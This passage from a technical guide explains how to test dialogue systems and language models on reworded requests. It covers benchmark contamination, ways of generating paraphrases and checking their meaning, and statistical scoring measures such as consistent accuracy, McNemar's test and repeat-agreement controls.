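| I don't want it any more. | 0 | 0 | Yes, before the order ships |
| Track my order. | 2 | 0.67 | No |
| Don't cancel my order. | 3 | 0.86 | No |

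A filter with a threshold of 0.80 would treat the last message as a duplicate and miss the true paraphrase. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the paraphrase has the lowest ratio of the three. If both "Cancel my order" and "I don't want it any more" came from one seed sentence, developers would need a record of their source to know to keep them together.

In Bayizere's data, a patient's report of a fever and a rash has a word overlap of 0.40 with a relative's report of the same symptoms, measured as the share of all distinct words in the pair that occur in both. The project's near-duplicate filter has a threshold of 0.85, so it would not link the two reports. They are in the same group because the person who wrote them recorded them as one concept.

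A paraphrase of a test item in the training data does more harm in some tasks than in others. A bag-of-words classifier learns no word weights for "I don't want it any more" from a sentence that shares no words with it, although a pretrained network might benefit. In factual question answering, a paraphrase in training supplies the answer to the test question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets that contained no exact duplicate questions and found that between 27.5 and 33.6 percent had a paraphrase in training.

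Lewis and colleagues did this by hand, because rules and automatic paraphrase detectors both miss true matches and produce false ones. For each test question, an expert read up to 50 training questions with similar answers. In a sample of 100 matches, 81 differed by only one or two words, so a good near-duplicate filter might have caught most of them. It would probably have missed pairs like "who led the conquest of the incas in south america" and "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru", which share only the words "who", "the" and "in".

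On one of the datasets, the language model BART answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly when a paraphrase was in the training data, but only 10.2 percent when the answer was there and the question was not. A system that could look things up in Wikipedia scored 71.3 and 48.3 percent in the same two cases. Repeated questions may be easier because they concern better-known facts, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap for BART.

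### New wordings and new meanings

Developers can also hold out every wording of a request, so that the system has to work out a response that never occurred in training. This harder test measures how well the system handles new requests, rather than new wordings of requests it was trained on.

*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of test on systems that turn English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The usual "question split" allows the same query to appear in training and test as long as the questions differ. For example, "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" might be in training and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" in the test, although both need the same query with a different course filled in.

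The "query split" replaces names and numbers in each query with placeholders and treats queries that then match as one. It assigns each such query, with all its questions, to a single portion of the data. This is a grouped split that groups questions by meaning instead of by the source of their wording.

They also built a deliberately limited baseline. It collects query templates from the training data, chooses one for each new question and fills the gaps with words from the question. It can't produce a query whose template was not in training, so it was bound to score zero on the query split, but it did surprisingly well on the question split. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of a neural network that writes queries piece by piece and can copy words from the question.

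| Dataset | Baseline, question split | Baseline, query split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar (academic papers) | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |

On Advising, the baseline beat every other system tested. On three other datasets, it scored 0 or 1 percent even on the question split. Those datasets had little more than one question per query, so most of the test queries were new under either split.

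*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses a stricter version that also hides the names of tables and columns. A query that looks up a teacher by course and one that looks up a river by state then count as the same if they have the same structure.

A low score on the query split is not evidence of surface-pattern dependence. Suppose the shop bot's training data include requests to cancel an item and requests to change an address, but never both together. If the bot fails on "Cancel the kettle and send the mugs to my sister", the cause may be the new combination, even though every word is familiar. To test wording, testers must keep the required response within what the system has learned and change only how the customer asks for it.

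The question split only weakly keeps paraphrases of test items out of training. In Advising, crowd workers' paraphrases of one original question could end up in both the training and test sets, so a score of 80 percent there may overstate how well a system would handle questions from new writers.

### Language models with unknown training data

A grouped split requires access to the training data. Companies rarely publish what their language models were trained on, so a tester usually can't tell whether a test wording, or a close paraphrase of it, was included.

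The companies' own filters can miss paraphrases, because many look for exact sequences of words or characters. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, reworded the questions of a multiple-choice exam until such a filter no longer matched them. When they trained the language model Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions, its score on the original exam rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent. This was a deliberate worst case, but copies with the same meaning also get into training data by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for programming problems equivalent to test problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the matching pairs they found. *Silicon Bureaucracy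 and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other ways reworded test material can survive deduplication, including through online discussions and synthetic data.

Yang and colleagues recommend fresh exams that testers use only once. For a dialogue system, this means writing new paraphrases after the model's training ends and keeping them offline until the test. Developers also have to keep the paraphrases out of their instructions to the model, including any example conversations, and out of any fine-tuning data.

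Newly written paraphrases can't have leaked from the test file, but the training data may still contain the same wording. Many people have probably typed "I don't want it any more" on the web. A longer, more specific request, such as one about a kettle bought for a sister who has since received another, is more likely to be new. A web search can show that a sentence already exists, but finding nothing does not prove that it was absent from the training data.

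Uncertainty about whether a paraphrase appeared in training affects passes more than failures. A model that reliably handles "Cancel my order" but not a newly written paraphrase is sensitive to wording, whatever it was trained on. If it handles both, it may have passed because the paraphrase was also familiar from training.

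## Producing paraphrases and checking that the meaning is unchanged

Testers can get paraphrases from a thesaurus, a paraphrase database, translation software, labelled examples, paid workers or a language model. Each source sometimes produces a sentence that needs a different response than the original does. If testers don't notice, they will mark a system wrong for responding correctly.

### Six ways to reword one request

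Suppose the shop's testers want to reword "Please cancel the kettle I ordered today." The sentences in the table are made up, but the mistakes resemble ones researchers have reported.

| Method | Usable paraphrase | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Please cancel the kettle I purchased today. | Please offset the kettle I ordered today. |
| Paraphrase database | Please call off the kettle I ordered today. | Please cancel the kettle I ordered yesterday. |
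| Back-translation | Please cancel today's order for the kettle. | Please cancel the boiler I ordered today. |
| Generation from a labelled meaning | I'd like to cancel the kettle from today. | Cancel the kettle if it won't arrive today. |
| Crowd workers | I don't want the kettle I bought today any more. | Did you cancel the kettle I ordered today? |
| Prompted language model | I've changed my mind about today's kettle, so please cancel it. | Kindly rescind the acquisition of a kettle that I effected today. |

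In synonym substitution, a program replaces one or more words of a sentence with synonyms from a thesaurus and leaves the sentence structure unchanged. Mistakes arise because most words have several senses. "Cancel" can also mean to balance something out, which is why the table includes "offset". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by a program that used WordNet, a database of English word senses, to mislead a news classifier. They found that 20.2 percent were synonyms for the original word as used in the sentence, while 75.4 percent were synonyms for a different sense of it. All of these replacements came from sentences that had fooled the classifier, so ordinary substitution may produce fewer mistakes.

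A program can also hide a word and use a model such as BERT to fill the gap. The new word usually fits the sentence but can change its meaning, as when "keep" replaces "cancel" in "Please cancel my order." Among BERT's top 30 suggestions for a word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms.

A paraphrase database lists whole phrases as well as words. Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013), in *PPDB*, extracted about 170 million English paraphrase pairs from translated texts. They treated two English phrases as paraphrases if both had the same foreign translation. For example, "thrown into jail" and "imprisoned" both corresponded to the German "festgenommen". They estimated the probability that a phrase e₁ has the paraphrase e₂ by adding up the routes through every shared translation f:

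p(e₂ | e₁) ≈ Σ p(e₂ | f) × p(f | e₁)

Suppose translators turn "cancel" into "stornieren" 60 percent of the time and "absagen" 40 percent of the time. If "stornieren" becomes "call off" in 5 percent of translations back into English, and "absagen" does so in 50 percent, the probability that "cancel" comes back as "call off" is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.23.

A program rewords the request by finding "cancel" in the database and substituting a high-scoring entry. But some entries are not paraphrases. In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues list pairs such as "close" and "open", "france" and "germany", and "least three" and "least two". Equivalence was the most common relation in the smallest edition, which has 700,000 pairs, but most of the 77 million pairs in the largest edition were unrelated. A later release, which Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues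 describe in *PPDB 2.0*, ranks the pairs better and labels how the phrases in each pair are related in meaning.

In back-translation, a program translates the whole sentence into another language and then back into English, keeping several of the most probable results. This can change the word order as well as the words, although the results are often nearly copies of the original. An ambiguous word in the other language can cause mistakes. For example, the Spanish "hervidor" can come back as either "kettle" or "boiler".

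Paraphrases can also be generated from a labelled meaning, which is an intent and its slots, here cancelling, "kettle" and "today". In *Robust Spoken Language Understanding via Paraphrasing*, Ray, Shen and Jin (2018) replaced the slot values in flight requests with labels such as "@to.city". They paired requests that had the same intent and the same set of slots, then put the values from one request into both. This guarantees that the labels match, but the labels may leave out part of the meaning. One pair was a request for "a flight" on a Thursday and a request to "show all thursday flights". A search tool could respond to both with the same list, but a booking agent could not. "Cancel the kettle if it won't arrive today" also has the same intent and slots as the original request, but the customer may be happy to keep the kettle.

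### Crowd workers and language models

People can reword a request more freely than these programs, but they need checking too. Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of Incorrect Paraphrases in Crowdsourced User Utterances*, asked crowd workers to paraphrase 40 requests to bots. Each worker wrote three paraphrases of a request, and software rejected any that left out a slot value. The resulting dataset, Para-Quality, has 6,000 paraphrases, of which only 61 percent were correct. The others had one or more of these faults:

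| Fault | Original | Worker's version |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Estimate the taxi fare from the airport to home | Tell me about the far from airport to home |
| Grammar or word choice | Estimate the taxi fare from the airport to home | How much for taxi from airport to home |
| Changed meaning | Is the TV in the house off? | Can you turn off the TV in the house if it's on? |
| Answer instead of paraphrase | Estimate the taxi fare from the airport to home | Airport to home is $50 |
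| Cheating | Request a taxi from airport to home | From airport to home |

A few workers also translated the request into another language. The worker who wrote the last entry removed a few more words from the request each time.

The 39 percent of faulty paraphrases includes some that call for the same response as the original, such as "How much for taxi from airport to home", so the figure doesn't measure how often the meaning changed. Real customers write like that, so a tester might keep this paraphrase but move misspelled ones to a separate test of spelling.

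Whether a paraphrase is acceptable sometimes depends on how the bot replies. One worker turned "Are the burglar alarms in the office malfunctioning?" into "Are the office alarms working?" The two questions need opposite answers if the bot replies only "yes" or "no", but the same answer suits both if it replies "They're working".

Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues also trained classifiers to find the faults automatically. When one classifier flagged a paraphrase for changed meaning, it was right 80 percent of the time, but it found only 12 percent of the paraphrases whose meaning had changed. Another found 78 percent of them, but only 17 percent of its flags were right. Modern language models are much better at this, though they also make mistakes.

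In 2023, *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study about banking, using a version of GPT-3.5 instead of workers. The researchers prompted the model to act as a crowd worker who earned a living from paraphrasing. ChatGPT's paraphrases contained 1,218 different words, compared with 946 in the workers'. They also varied more in structure, with an average tree edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical structure into another's) of 19.0, compared with 13.7 for the workers. When the researchers banned some overused words, ChatGPT's vocabulary was still larger, at 1,656 words compared with 1,487.

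The researchers then trained BERT classifiers on paraphrases of requests from five existing datasets and tested them on the remaining requests in each dataset. The table gives the percentage of requests whose intent the classifiers identified correctly.

| Dataset | Trained on workers' paraphrases | Trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| ATIS | 79.5 | 87.6 |
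| Liu | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| CLINC150 | 95.4 | 98.1 |
| Snips | 98.9 | 99.1 |

ChatGPT's paraphrases were clearly better training data in three cases and about as good in the other two, at roughly one six-hundredth of the price. The researchers caution that ChatGPT's own training data may have included these datasets.

Paraphrases that make good training data may not make good test data. About 5 percent of ChatGPT's paraphrases were odd, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" ChatGPT also avoided slang and never swapped "NY" for "New York", so a test made from its output would not cover those variations. One of the researchers read all the paraphrases and judged every one valid, which is encouraging, but agreement can't be measured with one judge. Given the same instructions, the open model Falcon-40B sometimes answered a request instead of rewording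 it, as some crowd workers had.

Today's models are far more capable than either of these, but testers still have to tell them what must stay the same. The prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, specifies five paraphrases that preserve the meaning and avoid negations.

### Searching for paraphrases that fail

Instead of keeping every valid paraphrase, testers can look for the ones that cause trouble. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* did this in 2019 with a neural network that handled requests about weather and alarms. The researchers proceeded as follows:

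1. They generated up to five variations of each test request with each of four programs. Three of these used back-translation, two through Czech and one through Spanish. The fourth was a network trained to reproduce sentences, with random noise added to its internal representation so that it produced something slightly different.
2. They ran the model and drew a sample from the variations for which it predicted a different intent than it had for the original.
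3. Two people relabelled each sampled variation by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They removed sentences that were meaningless or ambiguous.

The model got the intent and every slot right for 87.1 percent of the original requests, but for an average of only 29.2 percent of the selected variations. Combining five copies of the model from separate training runs raised the average only to 31.2 percent, so the failures were not specific to a single run.

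Adding Czech and Spanish back-translations to the training data raised it to 40.3 percent, but accuracy on the original requests fell to 86.4 percent. Also penalising the model for treating a request and its paraphrase differently gave the best average, 41.3 percent, but lowered accuracy on the originals to 83.6 percent. Gains were generally largest when the training and test variations came from the same translation system and language, which is another reason not to train on output from the generator that produced the test variations.

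The relabelling mattered because some of the changed predictions were right. A translation program may treat "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" as paraphrases, but they are different intents in this dataset. In the earlier example, the noisy network changed "are the roads icy" to "are the roads snowy". If a road report mentions ice but no snow, a tester who copied the "yes" from the original would mark a correct "no" as a failure. Checking the intent label might not reveal the problem, since both questions could count as requests for weather information even though their correct answers differ.

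Selecting paraphrases that change a model's prediction raises the share that don't preserve the meaning. If 50 of 1,000 supposed paraphrases actually change the meaning, a good model might change its prediction for 40 of those 50, as it should, and for only 38 of the 950 true paraphrases. More than half of the 78 selected sentences would then not be paraphrases.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) found a milder version of this effect. People judged that synonym substitution had preserved the sentiment of 85 percent of ordinary examples, but only 71 percent of examples that a program had selected because the substitution changed the model's prediction.

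In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four programs that replace words until a classifier makes a mistake. They asked crowd workers whether individual replacements preserved the meaning. When workers saw the surrounding text, they at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved for only 24 percent of the best program's replacements. Most altered sentences contained several replacements, and one bad replacement is enough to change the meaning of a sentence. If a sentence has three replacements and their validity is independent, the chance that all three are valid is 0.24³, or about 1.4 percent. Using this kind of calculation, the researchers estimated that 96 to 99 percent of the successful alterations had changed the meaning. The exact figures depend on the threshold for counting a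 replacement as valid, but most of the classifier's mistakes were clearly not on paraphrases.

Careful relabelling removes the false failures, but the score on a selected set still can't tell a developer how often users will run into trouble. Two imaginary bots show why:

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases that changed the prediction | 50, of which 10 correct | 500, of which 100 correct |
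| Other paraphrases | 950, of which 900 correct | 500, of which 470 correct |
| Accuracy on the selected paraphrases | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 91% | 57% |

The selected sets make the bots look equally bad, although Bot B makes almost five times as many mistakes. Even the bottom row would predict users' experience only if the 1,000 paraphrases resembled what users type. The test should give far more weight to "I don't want the kettle any more" than to "Kindly rescind the acquisition". Testers can learn how common different kinds of wording are from real messages, such as the 1,357 that *Mind the Gap* (2025) took from people's conversations with chatbots. Selected paraphrases are more useful for finding faults to repair, since a representative sample may contain few examples of a rare fault.

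In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write paraphrases that cause failures, though on factual questions rather than dialogue. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. In the first stage, the model received rewards for paraphrases that preserved the meaning and differed from its other attempts. In the second, it received a reward only if another model that had answered the original question correctly gave a wrong or imprecise answer to the paraphrase. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked the meaning throughout, and paraphrases that failed this check received no reward.

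The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong, first with one paraphrase and then with at least one of five. A failure counts only if DeepSeek-V3 judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original.

| Model answering | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9 / 26.0 | 8.3 / 17.6 | 6.2 / 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 / 51.4 | 46.3 / 60.8 | 41.7 / 54.2 |
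| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 / 73.7 | 37.3 / 81.5 | 45.5 / 85.8 |

These numbers are failure rates for deliberately difficult paraphrases. The prompt suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few people use when asking a factual question. GPT-5, released in 2025, did far better than the other two, and newer models may do better still.

The check on meaning also affects how far the failure rates can be trusted. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5 percent of the paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions. At least three people judged each of 500 pairs, and their majority accepted 83 percent. The difference is small, but GPT-5's single-paraphrase failure rate on that dataset is also only 6.2 percent. If the check wrongly accepted even a few percent of the paraphrases, they could account for a good part of that rate, but not for the other models' rates of over 40 percent.

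Testers may not need a specially trained paraphraser. On TruthfulQA, with Qwen2.5-7B answering, single paraphrases from the trained model caused failures 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which was only prompted for the task. With five attempts, the rates were 85.8 percent for the trained model and 84.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3. However, the trained model is much smaller, so it takes less compute to run.

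### Checking the meaning before the test

It is safest to check paraphrases before anyone runs the system on them. A tester who has seen the results will be tempted to look for flaws only in the paraphrases that the system failed. Removing those paraphrases raises the score, even if every removal is defensible.

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. The testers write down what counts as a change of meaning. The instructions in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) list reversed negation and changed numbers, names or dates, among other things, and tell judges not to reject a sentence merely for its different wording or style.
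2. At least two judges work independently. They don't know which program or person wrote each sentence, or how any system responded to it.
3. The judges read each message in its dialogue context and write down the correct response, without seeing the label of the original.
4. The testers measure how well the judges agree.
5. A third judge settles the disputed items under a rule that the testers fixed in advance, and the testers then freeze the test set.

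Many studies show judges the original and the paraphrase side by side, and the wording of the question then matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking whether the changes preserve the meaning rather than how "similar" the two sentences are, because people may call sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. Hauser and colleagues also recommend highlighting the changed passages, since judges may not compare long texts closely.

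Testers can also check whether the judges are paying attention. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) included ten deliberately mismatched pairs in every 100. A judge who accepts these as paraphrases is probably not reading carefully.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), one judge accepted 95 percent of a model's paraphrases and the other 91 percent, and at least one of them accepted 98.5 percent. It follows that both accepted 87.5 percent and both rejected 1.5 percent, so they agreed on 89 percent. But two judges who accepted sentences at random at those rates would agree on 86.9 percent. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

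κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.89 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This low value means that the judges seldom agreed about which paraphrases were bad. It does not mean that the paraphrases were poor, because kappa is often low when nearly all the items are good. By contrast, the overall kappa for Para-Quality was 0.85, after two of the researchers replaced the crowd's inconsistent labels with their own.

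Context resolves some disagreements. Suppose a customer has two open orders, a kettle bought today and a set of mugs bought last week. The table shows the procedure applied to four rewordings of "Please cancel the kettle I ordered today."

| Candidate | First judge | Second judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't want the kettle any more. | Cancel the kettle | Cancel the kettle | Keep |
| Please cancel what I bought today. | Cancel the kettle | Ask which item | Keep, because the customer bought only the kettle today |
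| Did you cancel the kettle I ordered today? | Report the order's status | Report the order's status | Use as a meaning-changing edit |
| Please offset the kettle I ordered today. | Cancel the kettle | Ask what the customer means | Remove as unclear |

If the customer had also bought a toaster today, the second candidate would no longer be a paraphrase, and the right response would be to ask what to cancel. A judge who saw only the sentences could not have known this.

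It is better to keep a disputed item if the third judge can identify one correct response from the context, and otherwise to move it to a separate set where asking for clarification counts as correct. Removing every disputed item would be simpler but would make the test too easy. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), two assistants labelled the intents of 1,600 chatbot sessions without seeing a language model's labels, and they settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer. The model's labels matched the final human ones in 83.9 percent of cases. Most mismatches involved opening messages that were brief, ambiguous or contained several intents, and customers often write such messages.

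Testers can also repair a faulty paraphrase, as the native speakers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* did. The researchers marked the corrected sentences to distinguish them from those the model had written. Marking repairs lets testers calculate the score with and without the repaired items and see whether the result depends on them.

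## Scoring paraphrase tests and allowing for noise

Suppose a tester runs a system on 100 requests, each in its original wording and in one paraphrase, and gets these results:

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Rewording the requests changed whether the system answered correctly in 32 of 100 cases. It turned 18 right answers into wrong ones and 14 wrong answers into right ones. Because most of these changes cancelled out, accuracy fell only from 80 percent on the originals to 76 percent on the paraphrases.

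### Four scores from one table

Let a be the number of items the system gets right in both wordings (62), b the number right only in the original (18), c the number right only in the paraphrase (14), and n the total (100).

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n | 4 points |
| Share of results that changed | (b + c)/n | 32% |
| Robustness | a/(a + b) | 77.5% |
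| Consistent accuracy | a/n | 62% |

The accuracy gap is small because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The robustness measure comes from Guichard and colleagues, who calculate it separately for each intent i:

Rᵢ = |Cᵢ| / |Tᵢ|

Tᵢ is the set of paraphrases whose originals the system classified correctly, and Cᵢ is the subset of Tᵢ that it also classified correctly. Calculating robustness by intent can reveal a problem that the overall figure hides. Suppose 40 of the 80 correct originals are cancellations and 40 are tracking requests. If the system classifies 22 of the 40 cancellation paraphrases and all 40 tracking paraphrases correctly, its robustness is 55 percent for cancellations and 100 percent for tracking requests, but 77.5 percent overall.

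Robustness excludes the 20 originals that the system got wrong. This makes sense if the tester wants to know how well correct behaviour survives rewording. But a system that got only one original right, and also got its paraphrase right, would score 100 percent on robustness, so testers should also report accuracy on the originals.

Consistent accuracy has no such loophole. The version for state trackers is consistent joint goal accuracy, or cJGA, which *Know Thy Strengths* defines as

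cJGA = (1/n) Σ 1[f(zᵢ) = f(z̃ᵢ) = 1]

Here zᵢ is a turn with its dialogue history and correct dialogue state, and z̃ᵢ is the altered version. The function f is 1 if the tracker gets every slot right and 0 otherwise, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds. The researchers chose this measure because some altered turns may be easier than the originals, and gains on those turns could hide losses on others.

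The formula also works for meaning-changing edits, because each version has its own correct state. A tester could pair "Cancel my order" with "Don't cancel my order". A bot that cancels after every message would get only one message in each pair right, so its consistent accuracy on such pairs would be zero.

Consistent accuracy can't exceed accuracy on either wording, because any item that is right in both is also right in each:

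cJGA ≤ min(JGA on the originals, JGA on the paraphrases)

*Know Thy Strengths* adds a further limit, 1 minus the size of the accuracy gap, but this is never lower than the smaller of the two accuracies. (An appendix puts the ceiling at 0.75 for a tracker that scores 0.8 and 0.6. The correct ceiling is 0.6.)

Consistent accuracy also has a minimum. In the example, the system made 20 errors on the originals and 24 on the paraphrases. These affect at most 44 items, so at least 56 must be right in both wordings. Consistent accuracy could therefore be between 56 and 76 percent, and the observed 62 percent is near the bottom of that range. If success on the two wordings were independent, the expected figure would be 0.80 × 0.76, or 60.8 percent. The system gets the paraphrase right 77.5 percent of the time after a correct original and 70 percent of the time after an incorrect one, so its result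 on the original is a poor predictor of its result on the paraphrase.

### Several paraphrases of each request

Customers word the same request in more than two ways, so a tester may want to know how likely the system is to fail at least one of k paraphrases. Let θ be the share of an item's possible paraphrases that the system gets right. The chance that k paraphrases chosen at random all succeed is θᵏ. Averaging over the items, which E[…] denotes, gives

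chance that at least one of k fails = 1 − E[θᵏ]

Two systems with 80 percent accuracy on paraphrases can differ greatly on this measure:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of items, always wrong on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Right on 80% of the paraphrases of every item | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, use a related measure, the probability that two paraphrases of the same problem are both right or both wrong:

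P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

It is 1 for the system in the top row of the table and 0.68 for the one below it. Srikanth and colleagues also calculate the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording, which is E[θ(1 − θ)] divided by A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy. This share is 0 percent for the top system, whose errors depend only on which request it receives, and 100 percent for the other, whose errors depend only on how the customer words the request.

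Real systems fall somewhere in between. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of reasoning problems and found no model that combined high accuracy with high consistency. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5's failure rate on SimpleQuestions was 9.9 percent for one paraphrase and 26 percent for at least one of five, which fits this pattern. If every question had been equally vulnerable and the failures independent, the second figure would have been about 41 percent, so the failures were probably concentrated on certain questions.

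The chance of at least one failure stays the same or rises as k, the number of paraphrases per request, increases. A system tested with ten paraphrases per request will therefore tend to look worse than one tested with three, so only results with the same k are comparable.

### Whether the gap could be chance

A gap of 4 points on 100 items may be due to chance in which requests the tester chose. McNemar's test is a standard way to check this when the same items appear under both conditions. It uses only the items whose results differed between the two wordings, 18 in one direction and 14 in the other. The other 68 items had the same result in both wordings, so they provide no evidence about which wording is harder.

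If the paraphrases were neither harder nor easier overall, each of the 32 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 14 is then 0.60. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this exact version of the test to compare language models on Yiddish. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation:

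χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here that is 3²/32, or 0.28, which also gives a probability of about 0.60. The data are therefore compatible with no real difference in difficulty, but also with a large one, since a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to 15 points. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the split would be 180 to 140, χ² would be 4.75, and the probability would fall to about 0.03.

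McNemar's test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so the 0.60 is not evidence that the system ignores wording. A split of 16 to 16 would give a probability of 1 even if the rewording had caused every change.

The test also assumes that the items are independent, but several paraphrases of one request are not. Suppose the 100 paraphrases came from 20 requests, with five wordings each. If the bot can't cancel part of an order, it will fail all five wordings of "Cancel the kettle but keep the mugs" for the same reason, so those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

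*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that allows for this. It starts from the ordinary standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary between samples of items, and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different items in one cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If a system scores 80 percent on the 100 paraphrases, the ordinary standard error is 4 points. If each request's five paraphrases always succeed or fail together, the clustered standard error is 8.9 points, the same as for 20 independent items. If results within a request are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

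In simulations, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that clustered standard errors averaged about 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones. The difference increased with cluster size and with the correlation within clusters.

Instead of using the formula, testers can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. The software package that *evalci* (2026) describes draws whole clusters. For the accuracy gap, a tester would average the results on each request's paraphrases, subtract that average from the result on the original, and resample the 20 requests rather than the 100 sentences. Writing more paraphrases measures more precisely how wording affects those 20 requests, but it can't make up for having so few requests.

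### Running the same wording twice

None of these calculations shows how many of the 32 changes the paraphrases caused. If rerunning the originals would have changed 30 results, the paraphrases may have had almost no effect.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this kind of variation prediction noise, and the variation due to the choice of test questions data noise. The total variance is the sum of the two. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant when Wang treated their scores as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies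 to comparing two wordings instead of two models.

To measure how often a rewording changes the output, a tester can use repeat agreement, which is how often two runs of the same wording give the same output, as a control. For example, if two runs of the same wording agree 95 percent of the time, but a request and its paraphrase agree 68 percent of the time, rewording lowers agreement by 27 percentage points. The tester should compare the outputs themselves rather than their correctness scores, because a system that wrongly books a flight in one run and wrongly reports the weather in another would get the same score both times despite behaving inconsistently. If the system can change a database, the tester also has to reset the database before every run.

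*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured such a baseline for assistants that recommend products. It ran 50 prompts, with their wording unchanged, 30 times each on each of four model configurations, for 6,000 runs in total.

### JudgeSense

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) applied this control to judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' output. They reworded the instruction to the judge instead of a customer's request, but the design would work equally well for a dialogue system. The study is also relevant because testers increasingly use judges to score dialogue systems.

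The benchmark has 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. The judge decides whether a statement is true (250 items), rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), chooses the more relevant of two passages (250) or chooses the better of two responses (130). Each item comes with two wordings of the same instruction. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

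Every judge received each instruction twice, so it evaluated each item four times. Bellibatlu and colleagues then calculated

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

where JSS, the Judge Sensitivity Score, is the share of items on which two verdicts are identical. JSS_para compares verdicts under different wordings, and JSS_rep, the repeat agreement, compares verdicts under the same wording. For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same true-or-false verdict 100 percent of the time when the instruction was unchanged and 95.6 percent of the time when it was reworded, so rewording cost 4.4 points. On coherence, the figures were 99.8 and 79.2 percent, a cost of 20.6 points.

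The study covered 25 judges from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba but not OpenAI. The table shows the average loss of agreement for judges whose repeat agreement was high enough.

| Task | Judges included | Average loss from rewording | Loss clearly above 2 points? |
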